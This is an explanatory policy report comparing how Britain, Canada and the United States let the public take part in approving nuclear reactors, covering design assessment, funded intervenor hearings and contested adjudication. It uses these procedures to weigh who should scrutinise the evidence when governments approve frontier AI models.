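# Public participation in approving reactors and AI models: British design assessment, Canadian funded hearings and American adjudication

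## How reactors are approved and why this bears on AI models

Nuclear reactor licensing is the process by which a government decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Countries with nuclear power generally give this decision to a specialist regulator, and many let the public take some part in it. Britain, Canada and the United States involve the public in quite different ways. British regulators assess a reactor design in steps, publish their findings and take written comments. In Canada, a tribunal holds public hearings, and the regulator pays some participants. In the United States, people whom a plant could harm can challenge the application before judges. Governments have now begun to decide whether the most capable AI models may be released, so they face the same question of who else gets a say.

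### Design, site and operator

Before a company starts building a reactor, a regulator has to judge whether the design is sound, whether the site is suitable, and whether the company is fit to run the plant. Design questions include whether the core stays cool when the pumps fail and how much radioactive waste comes out in normal running. An engineer can answer most of these before anyone has picked a site. Site questions concern floods, earthquakes, cooling water and the number of people who live nearby. Operator questions concern staff, money, training and management.

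In Britain, a company needs a nuclear site licence, which covers both the site and the operator, before it installs a reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety and security regulator, issues the licence. According to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, the applicant must show that it has a capable organisation and a suitable site, and that it can comply with 36 standard conditions. It also needs environmental permits and planning permission. Before licensing, the regulators can assess the design separately through Generic Design Assessment (GDA), when the reactor may not yet have a site or a buyer. The company that submits the design, usually the reactor's vendor, is called the "requesting party". GDA is voluntary, and some companies now apply for a site licence without it.

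The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft licensing guide (IAEA, 2026) divides the process into more stages, with a separate authorisation for siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Each country decides how to group and order these stages.

The BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, has been through both the British and the Canadian systems, and it shows that the questions can be decided separately. Its British assessment ended in December 2025. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations* records that the regulators found no fundamental safety, security or safeguards shortfall that could prevent the reactor's use in Great Britain. That finding does not give anyone permission to build one there.

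Canada's regulator reviewed the same reactor as part of a licence application. Ontario Power Generation, a provincially owned company, applied in October 2022 to build one BWRX-300 at its Darlington site. Staff at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) review applications, and its independent tribunal, "the Commission", decides them. The Commission granted the licence after hearings in October 2024 and January 2025. Its findings were largely about the operator. It concluded that the company was qualified, that its programmes would protect workers, the public and the environment, and that it would provide for national security and Canada's international obligations, according to the CNSC's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc*. The licence also has three "hold points", where work must stop until the regulator agrees that it can continue. These come before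 the company installs the reactor building's foundation, before it installs the pressure vessel, and before it tests the plant without fuel. Running the reactor will require another application and hearing.

At Darlington, the company got its licence to prepare the site in August 2012 but did not choose a reactor, the BWRX-300, until December 2021. The Commission then had to decide whether the environmental assessment from 2012 still applied. In April 2024 it ruled that the assessment did apply, because the BWRX-300 was not fundamentally different from the technologies originally assessed. Splitting an approval into parts gives everyone some certainty early, but it usually means that somebody later has to argue about whether the early judgement still applies.

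### The working vocabulary

A *safety case* is the documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a designer might claim that the core will stay cool for several days if the plant loses outside power. The argument might be that water flows down by gravity from a tank above the reactor, with no pump to fail. The evidence would be calculations and test results. Real safety cases run to thousands of pages. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) explains that they also sort the plant's components by how much safety depends on them. The car and aviation industries use safety cases too. Much of the dispute over public participation is about who may read this material and who may challenge it.

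The least demanding way for a member of the public to raise a question or objection is a *written comment*, which doesn't require anyone to hold a hearing. During the British assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, the company behind the design invited comments, and UK HPR1000's *The GDA process* points readers to an account of how it received and managed them. Someone worried about spent fuel could write in without having to show any special interest in the matter.

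An *intervenor* is a person or group that takes part in a licensing proceeding without being the applicant or the regulator's staff. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Getting involved* distinguishes intervenors, such as a resident who files a submission on the application, from people who only observe a hearing. Canada also has *participant funding*, money that the regulator gives intervenors, under rules set in advance, so that they can study the documents and respond. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* shows that the Canadian Environmental Law Association has an agreement under this programme to review the staff's oversight reports for 2024 and take part in the Commission's meeting on them. Those reports concern the regulator's continuing oversight, but the programme also covers licence applications.

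In the United States, an intervenor must first be admitted as a party, which requires *standing*. To have standing, a person must show that the decision could harm their own interests. A family living a few miles from a proposed reactor can cite the harm an accident would do to its health and house, but someone across the country who objects to nuclear power in general ordinarily cannot show standing. The would-be party must also submit at least one "contention", a specific and supported challenge to the application. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, proposed to rule on the two requirements separately, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains.

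Parties who get through reach *adjudication*, in which they argue defined issues with evidence before judges, who rule on them. An environmental group might say that the applicant has underestimated how high a nearby river can flood. Each side files its experts' evidence, and the judges decide which estimate stands. The judges are lawyers and technical specialists from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining the NRC's Contested Hearing Process*. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule to speed up these hearings. The rule does not change the standards for getting a licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

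This *contested* hearing is different from the *mandatory* hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires for certain licences even when nobody objects. The NRC used to hold mandatory hearings after its staff had finished their review, and the hearings served mostly to confirm it. In June 2026 the NRC moved them to early in the review, when it thinks public input can be most informative (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

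*Written findings* are the published document in which a regulator states what it decided and why. A bare announcement that a licence has been granted would not count. In the Darlington decision, for example, the Commission had to explain why it was satisfied that the government had met its constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples. How much detail a regulator must give is still unsettled, even in nuclear regulation. In May 2026 the NRC dropped rules that had called for specific environmental findings in mandatory hearings, because it had concluded that the hearings do not require them (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, 2026).

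### Three procedures at different stages

The best-known public procedure in each country does a different job.

| Country | Procedure | Stage it belongs to | What a favourable result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Generic Design Assessment | Design, before or apart from any application to build | No construction yet: the operator still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning permission |
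| Canada | Public hearing before the Commission | Licence for a named company to prepare a site, build or operate | The licensed activity, subject to conditions and hold points |
| United States | Contested hearing | Application for a licence or permit, on the points in dispute | The NRC may grant the application if the rest of its review is also favourable |

The three procedures do different jobs, and a country could put one reactor through all of them, with a design assessment first, then a public hearing on the licence, and judges for whatever stayed in dispute. Comparing how long they take can mislead, because Britain's generic design assessment (GDA) settles nothing about the site and an American contested hearing takes up only the issues that a party has raised. The British public can also speak outside GDA, at the public examination that a large power station goes through for planning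 permission. One can, however, fairly compare the role that each procedure gives outsiders and what they can do with it.

### The question for AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Congress has passed no law licensing such models, but in the summer of 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models out of public access and later cleared one of OpenAI's for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) criticizes this practice for its secrecy.

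If a government had to approve a frontier model before release, the developer would supply the evidence and the regulator would weigh it. Who else should see that evidence, question it and receive reasons for the decision? The candidates include independent researchers, the hospitals and banks that would depend on the model, civil-society groups, ordinary users and other governments. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complains that Britain had no say and no recourse when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable.

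The split between design, site and operator carries over roughly to AI. The model corresponds to the design and the developer to the operator. The nearest thing to a site is the setting of a release, meaning who gets access, through what product and behind which safeguards. Policy writers already disagree about which of these a regulator should approve. Carnegie Endowment (2025) would fit any rules about models into a wider regime for the developer, because some dangers, such as sabotage by insiders, are not properties of a model. Ritchie wants requirements on the model itself because only the developer can fix certain faults, much as the law requires seatbelts in cars as well as careful driving.

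The comparison between reactors and AI models is weakest on timing. A reactor design on paper can't hurt anyone, so regulators can spend years assessing it before any fuel is loaded. A model has to be trained before anyone can test it properly, and it could be stolen while the regulator is still reviewing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives this as a reason to consider licensing development as well as release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs and might later have to submit a structured case, like a nuclear safety case, that a run is acceptably safe. An outsider who wanted to question that case would have to do so before the model existed, relying on the developer's forecasts of its capabilities.

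### What AI proposals have borrowed so far

Several proposals for AI borrow the safety case or the hazard scale from the nuclear industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort AI models into danger levels, as the US Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and would place federal examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at nuclear plants and large banks. It does not include public hearings.

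Other proposals draw on the regulation of aircraft or medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying a type of aircraft. The regulator would authorise a training run and, during training, agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. It would then check the results before allowing release. This process resembles a staged design assessment. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, examine drug approval as a template for regulating AI and find several areas where it fits frontier AI badly.

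The comparison is analytical, since nobody appears to have proposed GDA or the Canadian hearing as a template for approving AI models. No campaign or draft bill has worked out how a funded intervenor would study a language model, or what a requesting party would have to publish about one, and the evidence on how these procedures perform comes from reactors. The American approach is slightly closer to proposals in current debate. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, but this falls well short of letting outsiders dispute the safety evidence before a release.

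### Four positions

Under *staged assessment*, the British approach, the regulator's own specialists question the design in steps, and outsiders comment on the published reports. This approach is attractive because it can reveal problems while the design is still cheap to change. Supporters of *funded hearings*, the Canadian approach, want outsiders to address the people who will decide, and note that a right to speak is worth little to a group that cannot pay an expert to read the application. *Adjudication*, the American approach, gives a stronger right to fewer people. A party with an admitted contention gets a ruling on it, whether or not the regulator's staff find it interesting.

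*Confidential testing* comes from AI policy rather than reactor licensing. Government experts test the model in private, with the developer's cooperation, and the public learns at most the result. Defenders can argue that publishing a full account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help attackers, and that companies talk more freely to a tester who cannot punish them. Ritchie treats the second point as a serious concern for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to compel developers. Ritchie's answer is to keep the institute separate from any regulator.

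The positions differ on whether to admit anyone with a view, only people who could show personal harm, or no outsiders at all. They also differ on how much of the safety case outsiders may read, and on whether an objection gets a reply, a hearing or a binding ruling. Participation takes time and money, which is a stronger objection for AI models than for reactors because a model may be out of date before a year-long hearing ends. The safety argument for participation depends largely on whether outsiders find faults that the specialists have missed. If they seldom do, delay is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, and the argument for participation has to rest on what a government owes to the people who bear the risk.

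## The case for staged assessment by regulators, as in Britain

The main argument for assessing reactor designs early, as Britain does, is that a design is cheapest to change while it is still on paper. If an inspector notices that the cables for two backup systems run through the same room, where one fire could destroy both, the designers can redraw the route. Once the builders have poured the concrete, the same correction means demolition and delay, and the company has a strong reason to argue that the original layout was safe enough.

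GDA came out of the government's 2006 Energy Review. Experience with new plants had suggested that vendors should offer a standardised design and develop its safety case much earlier, so that regulators would need less time and future operators would face less uncertainty, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). The Environment Agency, which covers England, works alongside ONR and assesses radioactive waste, discharges and other environmental effects. Natural Resources Wales joins in when a company is likely to build in Wales.

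The regulators work in steps, each more detailed than the last, so that they find a flaw in the basic concept before the vendor has paid for years of analysis based on that concept. At the end of each step they publish their view of the design so far. The vendor can then stop, redesign or carry on, and investors can see what they would be buying. The public can read the inspectors' concerns while the vendor can still address them.

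Specialists make the decision at every stage. A full assessment by ONR usually covers 22 technical topics, from reactor chemistry to human factors, and the inspectors have to weigh them together. British law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. An extra valve might make one kind of accident less likely and another more likely. ONR therefore puts the overall balance of safety ahead of satisfying each of its principles separately. This counts against letting outsiders or judges settle single disputed points, because they would see only part of the design.

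Public involvement is a smaller part of the argument. ONR lists openness among the advantages of GDA, but GDA's main benefit to a vendor is less uncertainty about later licensing.

### From four steps to three

The first GDAs began in 2007 with four designs, and the vendors withdrew two of them partway through. EDF and Areva's UK EPR finished in 2012. Westinghouse's AP1000 finished in 2017, after a pause of several years. Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR took from 2013 to 2017, and the UK HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022. ONR approved these four designs. Only the EPR is under construction in Britain, at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, so a design can pass years of assessment without being built.

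Those assessments had four steps. In 2019 the regulators cut the steps to three to make the process more efficient. Under the revised guidance they also agree the scope of the work with the company earlier, offer results that fall short of full acceptance, and make more use of documents that vendors have already written for regulators abroad.

To have a design assessed, a company must apply to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and a minister then asks the regulators to begin. The department asked them to assess X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor, in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* explains that the choice of designs is a matter of national strategy and outside the regulators' responsibility. The regulators still decide whether to take on an assessment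 and whether to continue it.

| Step and usual length | What the company submits | What the regulators assess | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation, 12 months | An outline of the design and its main safety and security claims; the kind of site it assumes; the gaps between its documents and British expectations, with a plan to close them | Whether the proposed scope is worth assessing and whether the company is ready | A report, and a statement of the agreed scope and timetable |
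| 2. Fundamental assessment, 12 months | The main claims and arguments of the safety, security and environment cases; a list of possible faults and the protection against each; a frozen version of the design | Whether the claims and methods are sound, and whether anything would rule the design out | A report and a statement of findings, often with separate reports on technical topics |
| 3. Detailed assessment, 24 months | The remaining evidence, including research results, and a final, consistent set of documents | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Reports on each topic, and a decision or a further statement |

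The regulators closely examine samples of this material, mostly from the parts that matter most to safety, and assume that a weakness in the case as a whole will show up there. ONR can also hire contractors to redo selected calculations independently, at the company's expense. Sampling makes the work manageable, but it leaves a large amount of material that no inspector has studied in depth, and an outsider with the right expertise could be useful there.

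### The Rolls-Royce SMR

The Rolls-Royce SMR is a small modular reactor that would produce 470 megawatts of electricity. Factories would make much of the plant in sections for assembly on site. According to ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), the design was the first to go through the three-step process and the first to enter GDA before construction had begun anywhere. No other regulator had examined it either. Early assessment, if it is useful at all, should be most useful for a design like this.

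Step 1 began in April 2022 and took 12 months. Step 2 took 16 months, four more than usual, and ended in July 2024. During Step 2 the company submitted more than 900 documents, and ONR held more than 250 meetings and other exchanges with it.

Inspectors put their questions to a company in three grades. A *regulatory query* is a request for clarification or more information and doesn't imply that anything is wrong. Inspectors raise a *regulatory observation* when they find a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve, and a *regulatory issue* when they find a serious shortfall that could stop the regulators from accepting the design. An unanswered query can become an observation or an issue. For observations and issues, the company must write a resolution plan setting out what it will do and how long it expects to take. ONR publishes the observations and issues along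 with the plans, so an outsider can follow the more serious disagreements.

In Step 2 ONR sent Rolls-Royce SMR 208 queries and two observations, and raised no issues. One observation was about the development of the safety case, and the other was about the *probabilistic safety analysis*, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The company aims to show that the core would suffer damage less than once in ten million years of operation. Analysts have to calculate this figure, because it is too low to confirm by watching a reactor run. They add up the estimated frequencies of all the accident sequences they have thought of, so a gap in the analysis matters. ONR thought that the company could resolve both observations.

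ONR found no fundamental shortfall that could prevent construction, but it had not decided whether the design reduces risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It said it could judge this only from a more mature design and safety case. The company expected to produce at least two more versions of its safety case during Step 3.

At the end of Step 3, the company hopes to receive a *Design Acceptance Confirmation* from ONR and a *Statement of Design Acceptability* from the Environment Agency. The first means that ONR is confident the reactor could be built and run safely and securely on a site that fits the assumptions, and the second is the environmental equivalent. If significant problems remain but the company has a credible plan to fix them, either regulator may issue an interim version that lists them. If the problems are more serious, the regulator refuses and publishes its conclusions.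 Matters that depend on the site or the operator become "assessment findings", which a future licence holder must deal with.

These documents give no legal permission, but they are valid for ten years. When someone applies to build at a particular site, ONR does not intend to reassess what it has already settled unless the design changes.

In July 2024 the regulators expected to finish assessing the Rolls-Royce SMR in December 2026, 57 months after they had begun. The Environment Agency planned to open a public consultation in January 2026, according to its *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024). The consultation is now due to open in February 2027, writes Andy Pynn, the agency's strategic lead for new nuclear plants, in *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026). The agency planned to allow 12 weeks for responses and will not decide until it has considered them, so its decision can't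 come before late April 2027 unless it shortens the consultation.

In April 2026 Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract with the state-owned Great British Energy-Nuclear to supply Britain's first small modular reactors, on Anglesey in north Wales. The Environment Secretary has also granted the design "regulatory justification", a separate decision that weighs a new nuclear technology's benefits against its possible harms, according to the company's *Rolls‑Royce SMR Achieves Major Milestone with Regulatory Justification Decision*. The government has therefore committed itself to buying the reactor before the regulators have finished assessing it. The regulators can still refuse, but doing so would be more awkward and expensive now than in 2022.

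### Comments to the company

Members of the public comment mainly to the company that designed the reactor. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (March 2023) contains the current rules. The company sets up a website and publishes its submissions there, except for anything secret for commercial or security reasons. It must also explain the design to people without technical training, for example with plain-English summaries or animations, and it should provide a British telephone number for anyone who needs help with the site.

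Suppose a retired engineer reads the chapter on spent fuel and thinks the storage pond could lose water faster than the company has assumed. The engineer sends a comment through the website or by post. The company gives it a reference number and passes a copy to the Joint Programme Office, which the regulators run together. The company aims to answer within 30 calendar days and copies its answer to the same office. If it needs longer, it tells the engineer when it expects to respond.

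If the engineer finds the answer unconvincing and wants to press the point, they must submit another comment and wait again. ONR says the process is "not intended to encourage a continuing debate", and the company has to answer only the comment as written. The regulators see both sides of the correspondence and use it in their assessment where they think it relevant, but they don't have to tell the engineer who was right.

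Some of the rules limit the company's control. The regulators have the final say on whether it must reply to a comment, so it cannot dismiss one as irrelevant on its own. It should publish the relevant comments with its answers, so that other readers can judge whether an answer was evasive. Anyone who doesn't want the company to know their name can write to the Joint Programme Office, which forwards the comment anonymously.

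The public can comment from the start of Step 2. The regulators set a closing date for each step, and comments that arrive too late for Step 2 carry over to Step 3. The last closing date is about four months before the end of Step 3, so that the regulators have time to use the comments. The public cannot comment within GDA on a document that the company first publishes after that date.

The Rolls-Royce SMR drew few comments. ONR counted 40 in its July 2024 report, and the Environment Agency counted 36 during Step 2. Most were supportive. People suggested using the reactor's heat for homes or industry, welcomed the jobs, asked how the planning process worked, or raised the local effects of construction. Both regulators reported that no comment had directly affected their assessment.

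The comments the agency describes were mostly about subjects other than the safety evidence, so they are a poor test of whether outsiders can find faults in it. An expert would need some time to check even one technical chapter properly, and the comments process provides no funding for this. The figures still show that publishing hundreds of documents and inviting comments by itself attracts very little outside scrutiny.

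### The Environment Agency's own consultation

In Step 3 the Environment Agency holds a separate public consultation, in which people respond to the regulator. The agency publishes its preliminary findings, sometimes with a draft of the acceptance document, and invites views from the public, campaign groups and other government bodies. The consultation may last up to 12 weeks. The agency publicises it in areas where a company might build and holds events if needed. It then considers the responses, completes its assessment, and publishes a decision with reasons.

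This gives people something much easier to respond to. They can read the regulator's provisional view and say where they think it is mistaken before the agency has made up its mind, without first working through the company's technical submissions. For the Rolls-Royce SMR, there is also an unplanned advantage. No one had matched the design to a site when comments opened in April 2023, but by February 2027 people on Anglesey will know that the reactor is meant for their island.

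However, the consultation covers only the agency's part of the work. ONR's list of its own tasks for Step 3 includes no consultation on its preliminary findings about nuclear safety. Within GDA, the public can therefore respond to the agency's draft conclusions on radioactive discharges, but not to ONR's draft conclusions on whether the core would stay cool in an accident. For many people, the safety question is more important. Even if it is also harder for a layperson to judge, as supporters of leaving decisions to specialists might argue, that does not explain why outside engineers should have no draft to respond to.

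### How a company can avoid public scrutiny

GDA and the scrutiny that comes with it are voluntary. A company can ask for an assessment that stops after Step 2, as GE Vernova Hitachi did with the BWRX-300. It then receives a statement of findings but no acceptance document. The Environment Agency consults only when a company seeks the agency's Statement of Design Acceptability, so it does not consult on a two-step assessment. People can still send comments to the company during Step 2.

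A company that skips GDA and applies directly for a site licence also avoids the rules about hosting a website and answering comments. A vendor that expects awkward questions could choose this route for that reason, but there are ordinary commercial reasons too. For example, a company with a site and a customer may see little point in assessing the design separately.

In a 2026 position statement, ONR and the other regulators reply that the safety standard is the same whichever route a company takes. ONR wants roughly the assurance of Step 2 before it grants a site licence, and the equivalent of Step 3 before it allows construction that matters to nuclear safety. This can satisfy someone who cares only about the quality of the final technical judgement, but it does not help someone who wanted to see the evidence and comment on it while the design was still easy to change.

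There are practical reasons to have a company answer its own critics, even though it has an interest in making their objections look minor. Its designers know the design best, and the company would have to make any changes. Answering in public also puts the company on record, and inspectors who read a weak answer can follow it up with their own query, though critics cannot make them do so.

If the company disagrees with one of ONR's decisions, it can take the matter up with the decision maker, then with more senior managers, and finally with the Chief Nuclear Inspector. If it is still dissatisfied, it can ask for a formal review of how ONR reached the decision. Members of the public have no similar remedy under the comments rules. The regulators could correct this imbalance while still making the decision themselves, for instance by publishing a short reply of their own to each substantial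 technical objection.

### The plan for a two-year assessment

In mid-2026, after a government-commissioned review called for faster approvals, the regulators said they would aim to assess a reactor design within two years. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* describes this plan and a new policy of relying more on the work of trusted regulators abroad. The two years exclude Step 1, which involves only preparation. Steps 2 and 3 normally take 36 months in total, so the target would cut assessment time by a third. The regulators had planned to spend 45 months on these two steps for the Rolls-Royce SMR.

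The regulators hope to save most of this time by starting later in a design's development. In their experience, an assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the company submits all its documents at the start. They are therefore tightening the conditions for entering Steps 2 and 3, and have warned that significant design changes and late or poor documents will lengthen the assessment.

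This is in tension with the original argument for GDA. A stable design with complete documents is quicker to assess but more expensive to change. The Rolls-Royce SMR entered GDA with much of its design unfinished, so the inspectors had more chance to influence it but were assessing a design that kept changing. The regulators respond that companies can get advice before the formal assessment begins, through a separate programme of early engagement. That may preserve the safety benefit, but the public would lose out if the important changes were made in those earlier discussions, since the duty to host public comments starts only at Step 2.

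By spring 2027 the regulators intend to replace their separate guidance with a single framework covering both early engagement and GDA, and they hope to issue one joint decision on each design. They are also reviewing how they involve the public, which they want to improve, make more flexible and align with other regulatory processes to find efficiencies. They have not yet said whether the Environment Agency's consultation will continue in its present form. A joint decision would be a natural occasion to extend the consultation to nuclear safety, but it could equally be a reason to drop it, since 12 weeks is more than a tenth of a two-year assessment, not counting the time needed to read the responses.

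Staged assessment depends on having enough specialists. In September 2026 the Environment Agency told the Chancellor that finding enough nuclear expertise would be critical to carrying out the reforms alongside its existing work, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). A shortage of inspectors does more harm to a system that relies on them to find faults than to one in which other people are also looking.

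### Planning and permits

The public has further opportunities to take part once a company proposes a particular site. The Environment Agency consults the public before deciding whether to grant the permits for preparing the site, building on it and running the plant. The Planning Inspectorate examines the proposal and recommends whether to grant planning consent, and the Energy Secretary decides.

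These stages suit objections about traffic, wildlife, cooling water or the choice of site, but are much less suited to objections about the reactor itself. Someone on Anglesey who believes the Rolls-Royce SMR's emergency cooling is inadequate might reasonably wait for a real proposal nearby before spending months on the subject. If ONR has accepted the design by then, it will not normally look at the cooling again unless the company has changed it or new information has emerged.

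## The case for public hearings with funded intervenors, as in Canada

A Canadian with the same worry about emergency cooling could still raise it after a company had proposed a reactor nearby. Canada's regulator holds a public hearing before it decides whether a company may build at a particular site, and it considers the design as part of that decision. The objector would address the Commission directly, and one of its members could ask the company's engineers for an answer on the spot.

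The main attraction of the Canadian approach is that the company has to answer in public to people who can refuse it a licence. That gives it a stronger reason to take a point seriously than a comment on its own website would. The regulator's staff also have to defend their work at the hearing, because the Commission is free to reject their recommendation. In Britain, by contrast, ONR both assesses the design and decides whether to accept it.

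Participant funding also lets a small environmental group hire an engineer to spend a week or two on, for example, the analysis of a severe accident. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Participant Funding Program*, no other nuclear regulator in the world has such a programme.

### What the Commission has to decide

*Record of Decision DEC 24-H3* (2025) bases the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's findings about the company at Darlington on the licensing test in the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, which requires an applicant to be qualified and to make "adequate provision" for safety, the environment, national security and international obligations. The word "adequate" leaves the Commission's members a lot of room for judgement, particularly about how complete the evidence has to be before construction starts.

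The test also limits what an objector can achieve. Several people at the Darlington hearing talked about the project's economic effects or about energy policy. The Commission replied that it has no economic mandate and that Ontario's government decides the province's energy policy. Someone who thinks wind power would be cheaper can say so at a hearing, but the Commission will not refuse a licence for that reason.

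### Who may speak and who asks the questions

Hearings follow the Government of Canada's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Rules of Procedure* (2000). The Commission must announce a hearing at least 60 days ahead, and the applicant and the regulator's staff must file their evidence at least 30 days before the hearing. For major facilities, the Commission usually splits the hearing into two parts on separate dates. It has done this since at least 2006, when the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Public Commission Hearings* described the practice. In Part 1, the applicant and the staff present their cases and the Commission's members question them. The applicant and the staff return for Part 2, when the intervenors speak.

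Intervenors file their written submissions at least 30 days before Part 2, so they can watch Part 1 first, see which answers the members found unconvincing, and focus on those subjects.

A person can ask to intervene if they have an interest in the matter, or expertise or information that may be useful to the Commission. A physicist from the other side of the country can qualify on expertise alone, without showing that an accident would harm them. The Commission still decides whom to admit and may limit how they take part.

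The Commission's members ask most of the questions. If an intervenor's engineer argues that the company has underestimated how quickly pressure would rise inside the containment building, a member can put this to the company, ask the staff whether they checked the calculation, and then go back to the engineer. The Commission may also let participants question one another, but they have no right to do so. If the company gives a weak answer and the member moves on, the engineer can't insist on a better one.

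In an application for a new licence, the only "party" is the applicant. An intervenor is a "participant", with fewer powers than an American party. It can ask the Commission to rule on a particular issue or to summon someone who has a relevant document, but it has no right to cross-examine the applicant's experts. It also doesn't have to get a formal contention admitted before being heard.

This informality lets a farmer or a retired nurse speak for ten minutes without hiring a lawyer or learning the rules of evidence. It also lets the Commission hear dozens of people in a week, which would take far longer if each of them could question every witness. The disadvantage is that the Commission may not pursue an outsider's best point unless a member sees why it matters.

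### How the money works

Canada's Parliament authorised the funding in Part 19 of the *Jobs and Economic Growth Act* (2010), which implemented that year's federal budget. The Act also allows the Commission to recover the cost through fees. The programme opened in 2011.

The CNSC decides how much to offer for each hearing or review. It considers such things as the complexity of the project, the level of public interest and the number of Indigenous groups that the project could affect. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Guide* contains the rules for applicants. Individuals, Indigenous groups and non-profit organisations can apply if they have at least one of the following:

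- a direct local interest, such as a home near the site
- Indigenous or community knowledge relevant to the project
- Indigenous or treaty rights, established or potential, that the project may affect
- "value-added information", meaning new, distinctive and relevant information that would help people understand the project's effects

For-profit companies can't apply, and neither can people who work for the applicant or have a commercial interest in the project.

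A committee of at least three outside experts reads the applications and recommends who should receive funding and how much. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) appoints the committee and makes the final decision, so a regulator whose work the intervenors may criticise controls their funding. The CNSC's *Audit Report of the Participant Funding Program* explains that the committee exists partly to avoid the appearance of bias. Before recommending new awards, the committee also considers reports on whether earlier recipients told the CNSC anything useful. This discourages people from taking the money and contributing little, but a group that often annoys the CNSC might reasonably worry that the reports on it will be unfavourable.

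The funding can pay for an engineer, a biologist or a translator, for travel and administrative costs, and for honoraria to elders and other holders of Indigenous knowledge. It does not cover salaries or lost income. It can pay a lawyer to advise the group but not to represent it, which is less of a disadvantage in a Canadian hearing than it would be in an American one. Recipients must take part in the proceeding, and they normally get the money afterwards. A group that can't otherwise do the work may ask for up to half in advance.

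The requirement for new information stops the CNSC from paying ten groups to make the same objection, but it suits technical review poorly, because an engineer can't know whether a safety analysis has a fault before reading it. If the engineer reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong, local residents may be glad to know, but a committee looking for new information might not think the work was worth funding.

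The CNSC recovers the programme's cost through the fees it charges nuclear licensees, in proportion to the regulatory work it plans for each. In 2020 it considered charging each company directly for the participants in that company's hearings, but decided to keep sharing the cost, so Ontario Power Generation (OPG) was not billed separately for its critics' experts at Darlington. Electricity customers presumably bear some of the cost.

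The programme spent little in its first years, but demand has since outgrown its annual budget of $925,000 (all sums are in Canadian dollars). In 2019–20 the CNSC awarded $1,125,192 to 88 recipients, 51 of them Indigenous communities or organisations. It had to move money from other parts of its work to cover the excess, and the auditors warned that nobody had assessed how long it could keep doing this.

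### The Darlington construction hearing

The CNSC offered participant funding in October 2023, about a year after OPG applied, and the review committee met in January 2024. On June 27, the Commission gave notice of the hearing and set November 4 as the deadline for interventions.

Part 1 of the hearing was held online on October 2, 2024. Part 2 was held on January 8–10 and 13–14, 2025, in Ajax, a town east of Toronto, and by video. Six members of the Commission heard the application. Twenty people represented the applicant, including two from GE Vernova Hitachi, the reactor's designer, and more than 40 of the regulator's staff took part. The Commission considered written and oral submissions from 85 intervenors. It broadcast the hearing live and posted the recordings on its website.

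After Part 1, the members had follow-up questions, which the staff and OPG answered in later submissions. On April 4, 2025, less than three months after the hearing ended, the Commission granted a licence that runs until March 31, 2035. Its 114 pages of reasons cover each subject in turn, from the design and safety analysis to security and waste, so an intervenor can look up how the Commission dealt with the subject they raised.

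The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) originally offered up to $150,000 for this hearing. Eleven applicants asked for a total of $299,016.98, and the committee was allowed to exceed the limit if the proposals were good enough. According to the CNSC's *Participant Funding Program decision*, all eleven received funding, for a total of up to $191,863.98.

| Recipient | Maximum award |
|---|---|
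| Mississaugas of Scugog Island First Nation | $26,099.58 |
| Hiawatha First Nation | $26,015.88 |
| Northwatch | $23,033.00 |
| Saugeen Ojibway Nation | $22,975.80 |
| Métis Nation of Ontario | $19,140.00 |
| Canadian Environmental Law Association | $17,800.00 |
| Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility | $17,020.00 |
| Curve Lake First Nation | $15,779.72 |
| Nuclear Transparency Project | $13,250.00 |
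| Chippewas of Georgina Island First Nation | $7,750.00 |
| Paul Sedran | $3,000.00 |

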